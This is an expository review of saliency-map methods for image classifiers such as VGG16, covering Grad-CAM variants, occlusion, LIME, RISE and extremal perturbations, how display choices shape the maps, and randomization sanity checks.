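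*SVD-Fusion CAM* (Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues, 2026) treats Grad-CAM and HiResCAM as two ends of a range. Grad-CAM replaces each feature map's gradients with a flat pattern, while HiResCAM keeps them all. The paper's method keeps only the strongest spatial patterns that the feature maps' gradients share. The paper proves that the best single pattern always approximates the gradients at least as well as Grad-CAM's flat pattern. This result concerns small changes to the activations, so it does not solve the saturation problem.

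### Grad-CAM++ and positive gradients

In *Grad-CAM++*, Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017) were concerned that Grad-CAM handles small and repeated objects poorly. Their hypothetical example has feature maps of 80 cells in which three parts of an object activate 15, 4 and 2 cells, with a gradient of 1 at each active cell and 0 elsewhere. Grad-CAM's weights are then 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the smallest part nearly disappears from the saliency map. Grad-CAM++ drops the negative gradients and multiplies each positive one by a coefficient before adding them up. The coefficients are meant to even out such differences.

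On VGG16 they hardly do. Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, simplify the usual formula to

coefficient of a cell = 1 ÷ (2 + gradient at the cell × sum of the feature map's activations)

In VGG16's last convolutional layer, the product in the denominator was mostly between −0.2 and 0.15 for a sample photograph, which gave coefficients of about 0.48 to 0.53. Across 10,000 photographs, the coefficients also clustered around 0.5. Coefficients that are almost constant cannot equalize the weights, so the three parts in the example would keep weights in the ratio 15 to 4 to 2. A few coefficients were enormous because the denominator came close to zero, and Lerma and Lucas see no justification for those values.

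In practice, Grad-CAM++ on VGG16 is close to Grad-CAM without the negative gradients. In the 2 × 2 example, negative gradients no longer cancel the gradient of 0.9, so the active cell gets a positive score. But the top right cell would get the same positive score if it were active, even though its gradient of −0.3 means that it lowers the logit.

### Finer grids from earlier layers

None of these weightings can show detail finer than a cell. Earlier layers have smaller cells, such as those in the 56 × 56 grid of VGG16's seventh convolutional layer, but early layers respond to edges and textures that many classes share. When Selvaraju and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to earlier and earlier layers of VGG16, the maps for "tiger cat" became progressively worse at picking out the cat.

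Recent methods therefore combine layers. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) multiply fine maps from early layers by coarse maps from later ones, so that detail remains only where the later layers' scores are also high. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues found that combining layers helped a great deal with small objects but hardly at all with large ones, presumably because a large object already covers many cells of the coarse grid.

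### Covering parts of the photograph

Zeiler and Fergus, who introduced DeconvNet, also tried a more direct approach. They slid a square over the photograph and recorded the class score at each position. An occlusion map shows

score of a position = class score of the photograph − class score with the square at that position

A value is positive if covering the place lowered the score and negative if covering it raised the score, perhaps because the square hid a competing object. The calculation does not use gradients, so it works on any classifier whose scores the user can read.

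The size of the square limits the detail in the map. A small square may leave so much of the object visible that the score hardly changes, while a large one covers several things at once. Selvaraju and colleagues tried squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide on a photograph of a cat and a dog, and chose 35 as a compromise between sharpness and smoothness. Covering one square at a time also misses duplicated evidence, as with the two identical dogs.

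LIME covers many pieces at once. It first divides the photograph into segments, which are connected patches of similar colour, and makes perhaps 1,000 copies with different random segments covered. It then fits a weighted sum to the scores of these copies:

class score ≈ constant + sum of the weights of the visible segments

Copies more like the original count more in the fit. Each pixel gets the weight of its segment as its score. The outlines in a LIME map often follow objects closely, but they come from the segmentation software, which doesn't use the classifier. If a segment contains both an ear and some grass, the map cannot show which mattered.

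SHAP bases each segment's score on Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. A segment's score is the change in the class score when that segment is uncovered, averaged over every order in which the segments could be uncovered. If an image shows two dogs and uncovering either one is enough to raise the class score from 0 to 1, the first dog uncovered gets the whole increase, so each averages one half. Even 50 segments can be covered or uncovered in more than a thousand trillion combinations, so software estimates the average from a sample.

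RISE uses random masks instead of segments. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, start with a grid of 7 × 7 cells and switch each cell on or off with equal probability. They enlarge the grid with gradual transitions, shift it by a random number of pixels and multiply the photograph by it, which darkens the parts that are off. VGG16 then classifies the masked photograph. After N masks,

score of a pixel = sum over all masks of (class probability × mask value at the pixel) ÷ (N × average mask value)

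*Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that, apart from the effect of the masks' soft edges, a pixel's RISE score is the average class probability over the masks that leave the pixel visible. Suppose the probability is 0.8 whenever a dog's head is visible and 0.2 otherwise. Pixels on the head score 0.8. A background pixel with no influence scores about 0.5, because the head is visible in half of the masks that show that pixel. Since an irrelevant pixel can score well above zero, only the differences between scores within a RISE map are meaningful.

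The scores from all these methods depend on what replaces the hidden pixels. LIME's off-white patches over snow were one example, and black or blurred patches would change the photograph differently.

### Searching for the smallest sufficient region

Random masks mostly show useless combinations of regions. In *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) instead search for the mask that keeps the logit highest when everything outside it is blurred. They fix the mask's area in advance, for example at 10% of the photograph. The search starts with the whole photograph visible and uses gradients to adjust the mask in small steps.

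An earlier version of the idea maximised the score minus penalties for the mask's area and irregular shape. The resulting mask depended on how heavily the user weighted each penalty, and there was no natural way to choose the weights. Setting the area in advance removes most of this problem.

To hold the area fixed, the software sorts the mask values and compares them with a target list of zeros and ones. For ten pixels and an area of 20%, the target is eight zeros followed by two ones. A mask with seven zeros, two values of 0.5 and a 1 has the same total as the target, but differs from it by 0.5 in two places. Squaring and adding these differences gives a penalty of 0.5. The penalty pushes the mask towards the right area and each pixel's value towards 0 or 1.

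The masks must also be smooth, because a search that can adjust every pixel freely tends to find patterns that exploit the network's weaknesses and have little to do with how it normally classifies photographs. Fong and colleagues build the mask from soft-edged discs and give each pixel the value of the strongest disc that covers it. Ordinary smoothing averages neighbouring values, which would flatten the peaks and prevent small regions from being fully visible.

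They repeat the search for areas of 5, 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80%, and choose the smallest mask that gives a logit at least as high as the untouched photograph does. In one example, a mask of about 15% gave a higher logit than the untouched photograph, presumably because the blur removed evidence against the class. The chosen mask is the smallest sufficient region only among smooth masks of the areas tried, and only if the search found the best mask for each area.

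A sufficient region may also leave out parts of the image that matter. If an image contains two identical dogs, a mask that shows one is enough, so the other may stay blurred. Fong and colleagues also describe the reverse search, which looks for the region whose removal lowers the logit most and would have to remove both dogs.

### Detail and cost

The table uses the settings these researchers chose. The count for occlusion is based on the 21 × 21 positions that keep the square inside the photograph.

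| Method on VGG16 | What limits the detail | Passes through the network for one map |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, HiResCAM | Cells 16 pixels apart | 1 forward, 1 partial backward |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Single pixels, in regions chosen on the 16-pixel grid | 1 forward, 1 full and 1 partial backward |
| Score-CAM | Cells 16 pixels apart | About 512 forward |
| Occlusion, 64-pixel square moved 8 pixels at a time | Size of the square | 441 forward, plus the original |
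| LIME | Size of the segments | About 1,000 forward |
| RISE | Mask cells of 32 pixels | 4,000 forward |
| Extremal perturbations, six areas | Size of the discs | 9,600 forward and backward |

Software can process many masked copies together, so the methods' running times differ less than their numbers of passes. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues, for example, found that Score-CAM was only about eight times slower than the gradient-based methods on their equipment. Thousands of passes may be acceptable for a single photograph, but often only the gradient-based methods are fast enough for a whole dataset.

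The extra passes in occlusion and RISE measure how the score responds to large changes, whereas Grad-CAM estimates importance from the response to tiny ones. The review *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) notes that averaged gradients can become weak when the network is saturated. Even then, covering enough of the evidence can still reveal its effect.

### Why a smooth map can still be wrong

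These maps look smooth largely because of how the software builds them. Grad-CAM computes 196 scores, which bilinear interpolation stretches into the 50,176 shown in the map. A bright patch would therefore fade gradually at its edge even if the network's reliance on the photograph stopped abruptly there. Domeniconi and colleagues warn that this stretching adds artifacts and hides fine detail.

Even the errors in a RISE map are smooth. Each pixel is visible in about 2,000 of the 4,000 masks, and chance differences between these sets of masks make some pixels score too high. Neighbouring pixels are visible in nearly the same masks, so they have nearly the same error. The result is a soft blob, which is easier to mistake for evidence than scattered dots are. Petsiuk and colleagues show maps with such background noise and attribute it partly to the limited number of masks.

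Draelos and Carin compared smoothness and accuracy on a modified ResNet-34 with a single fully connected layer, a network for which HiResCAM's cell scores are provably exact. Crowd workers compared HiResCAM and Grad-CAM maps for 250 image-class pairs, without knowing which method had produced which map. For all 20 kinds of object, they chose Grad-CAM's map as smoother or rounder more often than HiResCAM's. For most kinds, they also more often chose Grad-CAM's map as more focused on the named object, even though it was less accurate.

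## What a side-by-side look shows

The simplest way to compare saliency methods is to put their maps next to one another and look. *Saliency Maps*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, does this for three VGG16 predictions. The first photograph shows a dog beside a copy of the book, the second shows the bowl of ramen, and the third shows an octopus on the sea floor. VGG16 labels the octopus "eel". It had no way to get this one right, because "octopus" is not among its 1,000 classes. Molnar used vanilla gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM to explain the top class for each photograph:

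| | Dog and book: "greyhound", 35% | Ramen: "soup bowl", 50% | Octopus: "eel", 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | The dog and some areas around the book | No clear pattern | No clear pattern |
| SmoothGrad | The dog and some areas around the book | Eggs, meat and the area around the chopsticks | Mostly the octopus |
| Grad-CAM | Only the area of the book | The egg and the upper part of the bowl | Even messier than for the ramen |

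Molnar judges these maps by asking which parts of a photograph contain relevant information, and then which of those parts the network might have used. The first question lets us reject maps that obviously make no sense, although Molnar isn't very confident even about that. We cannot answer the second by looking at the maps. For the ramen, SmoothGrad marks the chopsticks and Grad-CAM marks the bowl, and both would be sensible clues. For the octopus, SmoothGrad's map looks the most reasonable because it highlights the animal. But the network mistook the octopus for an eel, and a map that highlighted the sea floor might explain that mistake just as well, since eels live there too. Molnar therefore concludes that we do not know which map is right.

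### Why Grad-CAM might mark the book

Grad-CAM's greyhound map is the oddest of the nine. *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions* (Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) lists three reasons why an explanation may be hard to understand: the network reaches its output differently from how a person would, the method distorts what the network does, or the picture distorts the method's numbers. Any of these could explain the greyhound map, as could a wrong setting in the software.

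VGG16 may really have used the book. One could test this by covering the book, running the photograph through the network again and measuring how far the greyhound logit falls, then doing the same with the dog. Grad-CAM's map would be roughly right if covering the book lowered the logit and covering the dog hardly changed it. If covering the dog made the logit fall sharply, the dark area over the dog would be an error, whatever the effect of covering the book. A grey rectangle can itself disturb the prediction, so the test needs several kinds of fill and a control patch of the same size on the background.

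Vanilla gradient and SmoothGrad also mark areas around the book. Molnar made the maps with the software library tf-keras-vis, which takes absolute gradients by default. If he kept that default, bright pixels near the book show that the logit is sensitive to them, but don't confirm that the book raised it. Molnar advises readers to check any map against other methods, but these three all use gradients from the same network, so they could share an error.

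Grad-CAM may also have failed with the correct settings. It averages the gradients, which can make it highlight the wrong cells. HiResCAM skips that step, and running it for comparison takes little extra compute. If HiResCAM marked the dog, averaging would be the likely cause of the odd Grad-CAM map. If it marked the book, as Grad-CAM did, even though covering the dog made the logit fall sharply, the gradients themselves would be misleading, perhaps because of saturation.

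The chapter doesn't state which layer or preprocessing was used. The wrong layer seems unlikely because the library, according to its current *Source code for tf_keras_vis.gradcam*, finds the last convolutional layer unless the user chooses another. In *Grad-CAM class activation visualization*, the official example for the deep-learning library Keras, the user has to name the layer. Wrong preprocessing, such as forgetting to subtract the average colour, would change the network's input, and so would probably change the 35% as well as the maps.

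It is also easy to explain the probability by mistake instead of the logit. notebook.community's *Attention on VGGNet (Saliency and grad-CAM)*, a VGG16 tutorial for an older library, warns that results "might be suboptimal" unless the user removes the softmax step. For the greyhound, the effect could be large. VGG16 gave 65% of the probability to other classes. Suppose most of this went to similar breeds, such as the whippet, and the dog's general shape raised their logits and the greyhound's equally. The shape would then hardly change the greyhound's probability, so a map of the probability would leave most of the dog dark. The software would stretch whatever small positive score remained elsewhere to full brightness. The result could look like Molnar's map, though nothing in the chapter shows that this happened.

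If a wrong setting caused the misplaced bright area, repeating the calculation with the logit, the last convolutional layer and the standard preprocessing should move it to the dog. This check should come before the comparison with HiResCAM, which shows little if the settings are wrong. Molnar reports none of these tests, so the greyhound map remains unexplained.

### The same scores in different pictures

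Even with the right settings, the software has to turn scores into colours. Smilkov and colleagues call this step "surprisingly nuanced" and warn that it can greatly affect the viewer's impression.

Methods that trace the logit back to the pixels give each pixel three scores, one per colour channel, and the software must merge them. Julia-XAI, a family of explanation software, offers the sum, the norm (the square root of the sum of squares) and the largest absolute value. *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning* (2019) adds up the absolute values instead. The choice can reverse the order of two pixels:

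| | Pixel A: 0.02, −0.05, 0.01 | Pixel B: 0.03, 0.03, 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | −0.02 | 0.09 |
| Sum of absolute values | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Norm | 0.055 | 0.052 |
| Largest absolute value | 0.05 | 0.03 |

If the map keeps the signs of the scores, it also needs a colour for zero. Suppose the scores run from −0.5 to 1 and the colours from blue through white to red. *Visualizing Results*, a documentation page for Zennit, another explanation library, describes two options. One stretches the colours from the lowest score to the highest. Zero is then pale blue, a third of the way along, so pixels with no relevance look like weak evidence against the class. This option also gives −0.5 as strong a colour as 1. The other runs the colours from −1 to 1, which makes zero white and −0.5 half as strong as 1.

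Absolute values avoid this problem but hide the difference between evidence for and against a class. Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues warn that they can make the maps of two very different networks look similar. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) therefore presents its maps both with and without signs. But signed maps can be cluttered, because negative scores often lie beside positive ones, probably on the two sides of an edge. Such negative scores add little, but they are worth showing when they cover a whole object, as they sometimes do.

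Most software also rescales each map separately, so that its highest score gets the brightest colour. A map whose highest score is 0.01 can then look exactly like one whose highest score is 10. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) shows this by drawing one LRP map with four different scalings. The paper recommends a single scale for a whole set of images, based on the 99th percentile of all their scores. In Molnar's greyhound picture, the bright book shows at most that the book had the highest score in that map, which could still have been a low score.

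The way a saliency map is displayed can hide most of its scores. Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues measured this effect by computing integrated gradients for a photograph of a fireboat. They used GoogLeNet, another classifier from 2014, and made each pixel's brightness proportional to its positive score. The picture showed water jets on the left but neither the jets on the right nor the boat. It looked much like a picture of only the 500 highest-scoring pixels, which held 7.7% of the total score, because most of the other pixels were too dark to see. A viewer might have wrongly concluded that the network ignored the boat.

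Among the pixels that together held 75% of the total score, the highest score was about 25 times the lowest. If the brightest of these pixels had a brightness of 255, the faintest would have about 10, which looks black. Capping the scores at the 99th percentile reduced the ratio to 5 and raised the faintest pixel to about 50, which is visible. However, it also makes the top 1% of pixels all look equally important.

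Even the instruction to cap extreme scores is ambiguous. By default, Captum, a library for the PyTorch framework, caps the pixels that hold the top 2% of the total score, rather than the top 2% of pixels. This rule would cap at most about 130 pixels in the fireboat map. A cap at the 99th percentile affects about 10,000 pixels in an image of a million.

Viewers sometimes prefer a picture in which fewer scores are visible. Eye doctors compared two pictures of the same scores for retinal photographs and preferred the uncapped version about two to one, although it more often missed important features.

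Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, drew the same Grad-CAM maps as heat maps, contour lines or plain masks, and found that the format also affected how readily people agreed that a map fitted the object. Colour may matter less for some tasks. Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *See What I Mean?*, tried three colour scales and found that people's accuracy in judging whether a prediction was correct was close to chance with all three.

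Stretching Grad-CAM's grid over the photograph can also shift the highlights. tf-keras-vis places the centres of the outermost cells on the edge of the photograph instead of about 8 pixels inside it, so bright spots near the border move outwards by up to half a cell. This could matter for the outline of an object, but it is unlikely to move a highlight from a dog to a book.

The software usually lays the map over the photograph. Their colours can clash, and the viewer may mistake details of the photograph for details of the map. Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues use a grey copy of the photograph, or draw only outlines around the highest-scoring regions. Before drawing outlines, they fill small holes in the map and erase isolated specks. This makes a noisy map look clean without changing the method or the network. They acknowledge that the network may rely on a speckled texture, which this cleaning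 would hide.

### What looking can establish

Looking at the maps can expose gross errors. If a map is almost entirely black, or highlights a book as evidence for "greyhound", the user has good reason to check the settings, the method and the network. It can also raise suspicions about the training data. In a map for a retinal photograph, Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues noticed a highlighted notch that was not a sign of disease. They suggest that the network learned to use the notch because some makes of camera had produced an unusual share of certain disease cases. The map doesn't prove this, but researchers can test it.

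People tend to investigate only the maps that look wrong. If Grad-CAM had marked the greyhound's muzzle, few would have asked whether VGG16 used it. Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues warn that displays designed to highlight what people already consider important would encourage confirmation bias and hide the cases in which the network bases its prediction on something else.

Comparing maps by eye is a poor way to rank methods by faithfulness because viewers tend to favor clean maps. The Gradient's 2021 article *A Visual History of Interpretation for Image Recognition* compares maps of a doberman from an Inception network. It calls the vanilla gradient map "a little grainy" and presents several later methods as improvements because their maps are cleaner or sharper. The tf-keras-vis tutorial likewise calls vanilla gradient maps "too noisy" and recommends SmoothGrad. Neither comparison tests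 whether the noise reflects something the network does.

*A matter of attitude* (2023), which introduces new variants of gradient maps, is more cautious. It points out that papers usually show a few examples without explaining the choice, so a method may look better only for a particular class or photograph. Its own examples are therefore drawn at random from correctly classified test images. The new maps look sharper than the standard ones, but the paper does not treat this as proof that they are better.

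Random selection prevents researchers from showing only their best examples, but they still need a standard for judging the maps. Smilkov and colleagues inspected a random sample of 200 images and found SmoothGrad's maps consistently more coherent than those of vanilla gradient and integrated gradients. They considered a map more coherent if, for example, its highlights fell on the object rather than the background. The most faithful map of a classifier that relied on snow in the background would score poorly by that standard, however many images they inspected.

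## Proofs and randomization tests of whether a map depends on the network

A map cannot explain a network's predictions if the method would produce the same map whatever the network had learned. Researchers can test for this without knowing which pixels are relevant, by changing the class to be explained, the network's weights or its training labels and checking whether the map changes too. For a few methods, researchers have shown mathematically why the map hardly changes.

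### Clean maps that stay the same for every class

Nie and colleagues made maps of VGG16's response to a photograph of a tabby cat, first for the class with the highest logit and then for classes picked at random. The vanilla gradient maps were noisy but differed greatly from class to class. DeconvNet and guided backpropagation gave clear pictures of the cat that were almost the same for every class. Across 10,000 ImageNet images, maps of the same image for two random classes were on average much further apart with the vanilla gradient than with the other two methods. Nie and colleagues also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that VGG16 labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat. This changed the vanilla gradient map a lot but hardly changed the other two.

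The explanation starts with a theorem about a much simpler network, which has one convolutional layer with ReLUs and one fully connected layer. Its weights are drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with a mean of zero. If the network has enough filters, guided backpropagation approximately returns the input image, whichever logit it starts from. The network is untrained, so the picture in the map must come from the input image.

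A patch of two pixels with values 1 and 0 shows why. Each filter has two random weights, and its response to this patch equals its first weight, so its ReLU is on only if that weight is positive. In the backward pass, guided backpropagation adds up the filters whose ReLUs are on, each multiplied by zero or a positive number. If the weights have a standard deviation of 1, the first weight of these filters averages about 0.8, and the second averages 0 because it can have either sign. The sum is therefore proportional to (0.8, 0), which is a scaled copy of the patch. The same happens with any patch, because random filters that respond positively to a pattern resemble it on average.

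The vanilla gradient multiplies those filters by both positive and negative numbers, so the copies largely cancel and leave noise. DeconvNet discards the negative multipliers but includes filters whose ReLUs were off, so the first weight averages zero and the result is also noise. With max-pooling, DeconvNet sends each value back to the largest activation in its block. That activation is nearly always positive, so the sum again favours filters that responded to the patch. When Nie and colleagues added max-pooling to their random network, DeconvNet's map changed from noise to a recognisable image of a cat. Pooling does not select exactly the right filters, which may explain the odd texture in DeconvNet's maps.

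Small filters are essential because averaging recovers a few numbers far more easily than many. Nie and colleagues estimate that filters with 27 weights, like those in VGG16's first layer, need at most about 1,000 copies to keep the error below 0.1. In practice, a random convolutional layer with 64 filters gave a clearer picture than a fully connected layer with 70,000 units, even though they shrank the photograph for the fully connected layer.

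The theorem doesn't cover a trained VGG16, and the argument for that case is looser. Trained filters respond to particular patterns, such as edges, so plain areas don't show up in the map. Nie and colleagues also found that the weights leading into two units of the first fully connected layer had nearly the same distribution. They infer that the backward pass from any unit in that layer gives nearly the same image, so every class gets the same map. But two sets of weights can have the same distribution and still differ at every position.

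Their experiments are more convincing. When all of VGG16's weights were random, guided backpropagation still reproduced the photograph in fine detail. They then restored the trained weights layer by layer from the bottom. More of the background disappeared from the map as they restored the convolutional layers, but the map hardly changed after the eleventh convolution, although the fully connected layers were still random. A guided backpropagation map of VGG16 thus depends on what the convolutional layers have learned, and hardly at all on the fully connected layers that turn the convolutional output into class scores.

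### Randomizing the weights and the labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed two tests that work for any saliency method. For the weight test, they made a map from a trained network, replaced the last layer's weights with random ones and made the map again. They then randomized the next layer down, and continued until no learned weights were left. In a variant, they randomized one layer at a time and kept the learned weights in all the others.

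The label test shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of them. This network does no better than chance on new images. If a saliency method produces matching maps for this network and one trained on the correct labels, the method cannot reveal what connects the images to their labels.

They used Inception v3 for ImageNet photographs and small networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, but not VGG16. To compare two maps, they used four measures:

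- the rank correlation of the scores, which is 1 if both maps put the pixels in the same order
- the rank correlation of the absolute scores
- the structural similarity index, or SSIM, which compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows
- the correlation between histograms of edge directions in the two maps

The weight test on Inception v3 sorted the methods roughly as follows. The entry for SmoothGrad follows the description in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*.

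| Method | What happens as the weights become random | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | The map changes greatly | Pass |
| SmoothGrad | The map turns into a noisy picture of edges | Pass |
| Grad-CAM | The map changes | Pass |
| Guided backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM | The map hardly changes | Fail |
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients | The object's outline remains, but the signs change | Depends on the measure |

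Grad-CAM passed the randomization test, but its maps stayed about as similar to the originals, measured by SSIM, as those of the two methods that failed. Sixt and colleagues later found that a bug in the code for guided backpropagation had kept its maps identical even when the early layers were random. With correct code, the maps do change when the early layers are randomized, as the experiments with partly trained versions of VGG16 suggest. Guided backpropagation still fails for the later layers, because Sixt and colleagues got the same map after randomizing the last layer.

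Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no neural network. This output closely resembled a guided backpropagation map. The edges of a bird fall on the bird, so a viewer can easily mistake them for evidence the network used. The researchers also trained a network to estimate age from X-rays of bones. Guided backpropagation gave virtually indistinguishable maps for the trained network and for one with random weights.

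Even a very small untrained network can produce a saliency map that shows edges. Suppose the network slides one random 3 × 3 filter over a grey image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The gradient at a pixel then depends only on which of the nine nearby ReLUs are on. In an even area they are all on or all off, so neighbouring pixels have the same gradient. Along an edge, some are on and others off, so the gradient differs and the edge appears in the map.

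### Why integrated gradients can look unchanged

When Adebayo and colleagues randomized Inception v3, the bird remained visible in the integrated gradients map through several stages, and the rank correlation of the absolute scores stayed high. But the rank correlation of the signed scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

The reason is that, with a black baseline, integrated gradients multiplies each average gradient by the pixel's value, which doesn't depend on the network at all. Three pixels show the effect:

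| | Pixel A | Pixel B | Pixel C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 0 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Average gradient, trained network | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| Score, trained network | 0 | −0.08 | 0.54 |
| Average gradient, random network | 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.5 |
| Score, random network | 0 | 0.14 | −0.45 |

From lowest to highest, the absolute scores rank the pixels A, B, C for both networks, so a map that shows only strength would look much the same for both. The signed scores rank them B, A, C for the trained network and the exact reverse, C, A, B, for the random one. Adebayo and colleagues confirmed the effect by multiplying images by random numbers and finding that the input's structure dominated the products, especially for digits on a black background.

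Whether integrated gradients passes this test depends partly on how the user displays the map. Showing absolute values discards the signs, which were the part of the map that depended most clearly on the network.

### How positive-only rules lose the class

Sixt and colleagues ran the weight test on VGG16 and included the methods that pass relevance down from layer to layer. Excitation backpropagation, DeconvNet and the positive-only version of LRP all failed, as did guided backpropagation. In one example, positive-only LRP was used to make two maps of the same photograph, one for "Persian cat" and one for "King Charles spaniel". After each map was rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the L1 norm of their difference, a measure based on absolute differences, was only 0.000371.

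An example with two units in every layer shows how the class gets lost. Suppose the left unit passes 60% of its relevance to the left unit below and 40% to the right one, while the right unit passes on 30% and 70%. As a matrix, this rule has the columns (0.6, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.7). Going down another layer means multiplying by the matrix again:

| Layers passed | Left and right shares, starting from the left unit | Left and right shares, starting from the right unit | Difference in each share |
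|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600, 0.400 | 0.300, 0.700 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.480, 0.520 | 0.390, 0.610 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.430, 0.570 | 0.428, 0.572 | 0.0024 |

Each layer shrinks the difference to three tenths of its previous size. After five layers, about 43% of the relevance ends up on the left wherever it started. The product of the matrices is then close to rank one, which means that its columns are nearly multiples of one another. Every starting point therefore gives nearly the same pattern, and only the overall strength varies. This variation isn't visible in a heat map because the software rescales the values.

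VGG16 has a different matrix for each layer and photograph, but the same thing happens when all the matrix entries are zero or positive. Each layer mixes the patterns from the layer above, and the mixtures are more alike than the original patterns. Fully connected layers mix everything at once, while convolutions mix more slowly because distant cells have no inputs in common.

Negative numbers can prevent this. If the 0.3 in the example becomes −0.3, the two columns never line up, no matter how many layers follow. The gradient keeps the negative weights, so it does not have this problem.

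Sixt and colleagues measured the loss of information directly by starting with two random sets of relevance scores near the top of the network and propagating both down through it. They compared the two sets by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two patterns are proportional. For nearly all the methods with modified backward rules, it rose to at least 0.99. They also compared maps for the correct class and a random class on 200 images. The SSIM between the two maps was very close to 1 for the methods that lost the class information and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others.

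DeepLIFT was the only method with a modified backward rule that passed the tests. It tracks positive and negative contributions separately, but a negative weight can turn one into the other during the backward pass. When Sixt and colleagues blocked this exchange, DeepLIFT's maps also stopped depending on the class, which is good evidence that the exchange preserves this dependence.

Some repairs for LRP work only partly. One uses the basic rule, which includes negative contributions, in the fully connected layers and a rule that treats positive and negative contributions separately in the convolutional layers. On VGG16, the map then changes when the weights are randomized, but mainly in the brightness of whole regions. The details within each region stay the same, much as in Guided Grad-CAM. Contrastive excitation backpropagation produces different maps for different classes, but only its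 first step introduces negative scores, so Sixt and colleagues expect the problem to return in a network with more fully connected layers.

### When two maps ought to look alike

A method can fail the weight test because the maps for the trained and random networks should be similar. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a handwritten digit is the only object in its image. A trained network relies on the digit, and a random network also responds mainly to it because the background is blank. ImageNet photographs often have a single object in the centre, which may cause the same problem.

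They therefore designed tasks in which the correct map should differ from a random network's map. In one task, they placed two small ImageNet photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon. One photograph determined the label and always came from a group of five classes that included espresso. The other came from a group that included baboon. A ResNet-18 trained on these pairs reached about 77% accuracy. Its guided backpropagation maps highlighted only the espresso, while the maps from a random network and an ordinary ImageNet network highlighted both halves. Guided backpropagation and the vanilla gradient both passed this test.

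This result doesn't contradict the findings on VGG16. Yona and Greenfeld compared networks that had learned different things, while Nie and colleagues compared maps for different classes in one network. Guided backpropagation shows what the convolutional layers respond to, and further training could have stopped those layers from responding to baboons. Yona and Greenfeld's experiment does not show that the method could separate the evidence for "espresso" from the evidence for "baboon" in a network that recognises both.

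Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to testing maps by randomizing the network from the top layer down. They kept the trained weights of VGG16 up to layer 12 in their numbering, randomized the rest with five different seeds, and made LRP maps. The outlines of a fish and a golf ball remained visible, and the lake and grass still had low scores. This can be correct, because a pixel that the early layers don't respond to can't affect any later layer. A faithful map would give it a low score both before and after randomization.

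Strong activations also tend to stay important when the weights are random. Suppose two equally large groups of units feed a unit with random weights, and the first group's activations are all ten times as large as the second's. If the first group's total contribution is positive, the second group has only about a 3% chance of contributing at least as much. A part of the photograph that strongly activates the early layers will therefore probably affect the output of a random network too.

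So a similarity clearly above zero is not necessarily a fault. But this argument does not justify nearly identical maps for a cat and a dog on an unaltered VGG16.

### Why noise passes

Binder and colleagues' other objection is that noisy methods have an unfair advantage. SSIM includes a factor that compares the patterns of two maps A and B in each window:

pattern factor = (2 × covariance of A and B + C) ÷ (variance of A + variance of B + C)

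C is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If both maps have a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.8, the factor is about 0.8. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is about 0, and so is the factor. A program that coloured the pixels at random, without using VGG16, would therefore get a nearly perfect score. Vanilla gradient maps look much like noise, so part of their good result may come from the noise rather than from dependence on the network.

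Passing a randomization test is therefore never enough to show that a map is faithful, and whether a map needs to pass depends on its use. Explaining why VGG16 chose "tiger cat" rather than "boxer" requires a map that depends on the class and on the last layers, but finding local patterns that the early layers pick up may not. Sixt and colleagues give the example of brain scans for Alzheimer's disease, where low-level features may be enough to predict the disease and the image contains little conflicting evidence.

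Binder and colleagues recommend using the similarity score only to decide whether randomization affects a method's maps at all, not to rank the methods that pass. They had noticed that tests which cover pixels gave almost the opposite ranking on three networks, with guided backpropagation and LRP ahead of the vanilla gradient. Five of the paper's six authors had helped develop LRP, which does poorly in randomization tests, but readers can check the argument about noise without relying on anyone's opinion of LRP.

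Even a pass-or-fail test requires a threshold. *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods* (2023) counts a method as sensitive to a layer if randomizing that layer brings the SSIM below 0.99. By that standard, two maps with an SSIM of 0.98 count as different, although few people would see a difference. The result also depends on the network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied the tests to networks that locate objects and singled out EfficientDet-D0 for explanations that passed.

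### Revised tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to remove these problems in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Their Smooth test averages the maps of 50 slightly noisy copies of the photograph, as SmoothGrad does, before comparing the trained and randomized networks. It also starts randomizing at the first layers, so strong activations from trained early layers can no longer persist.

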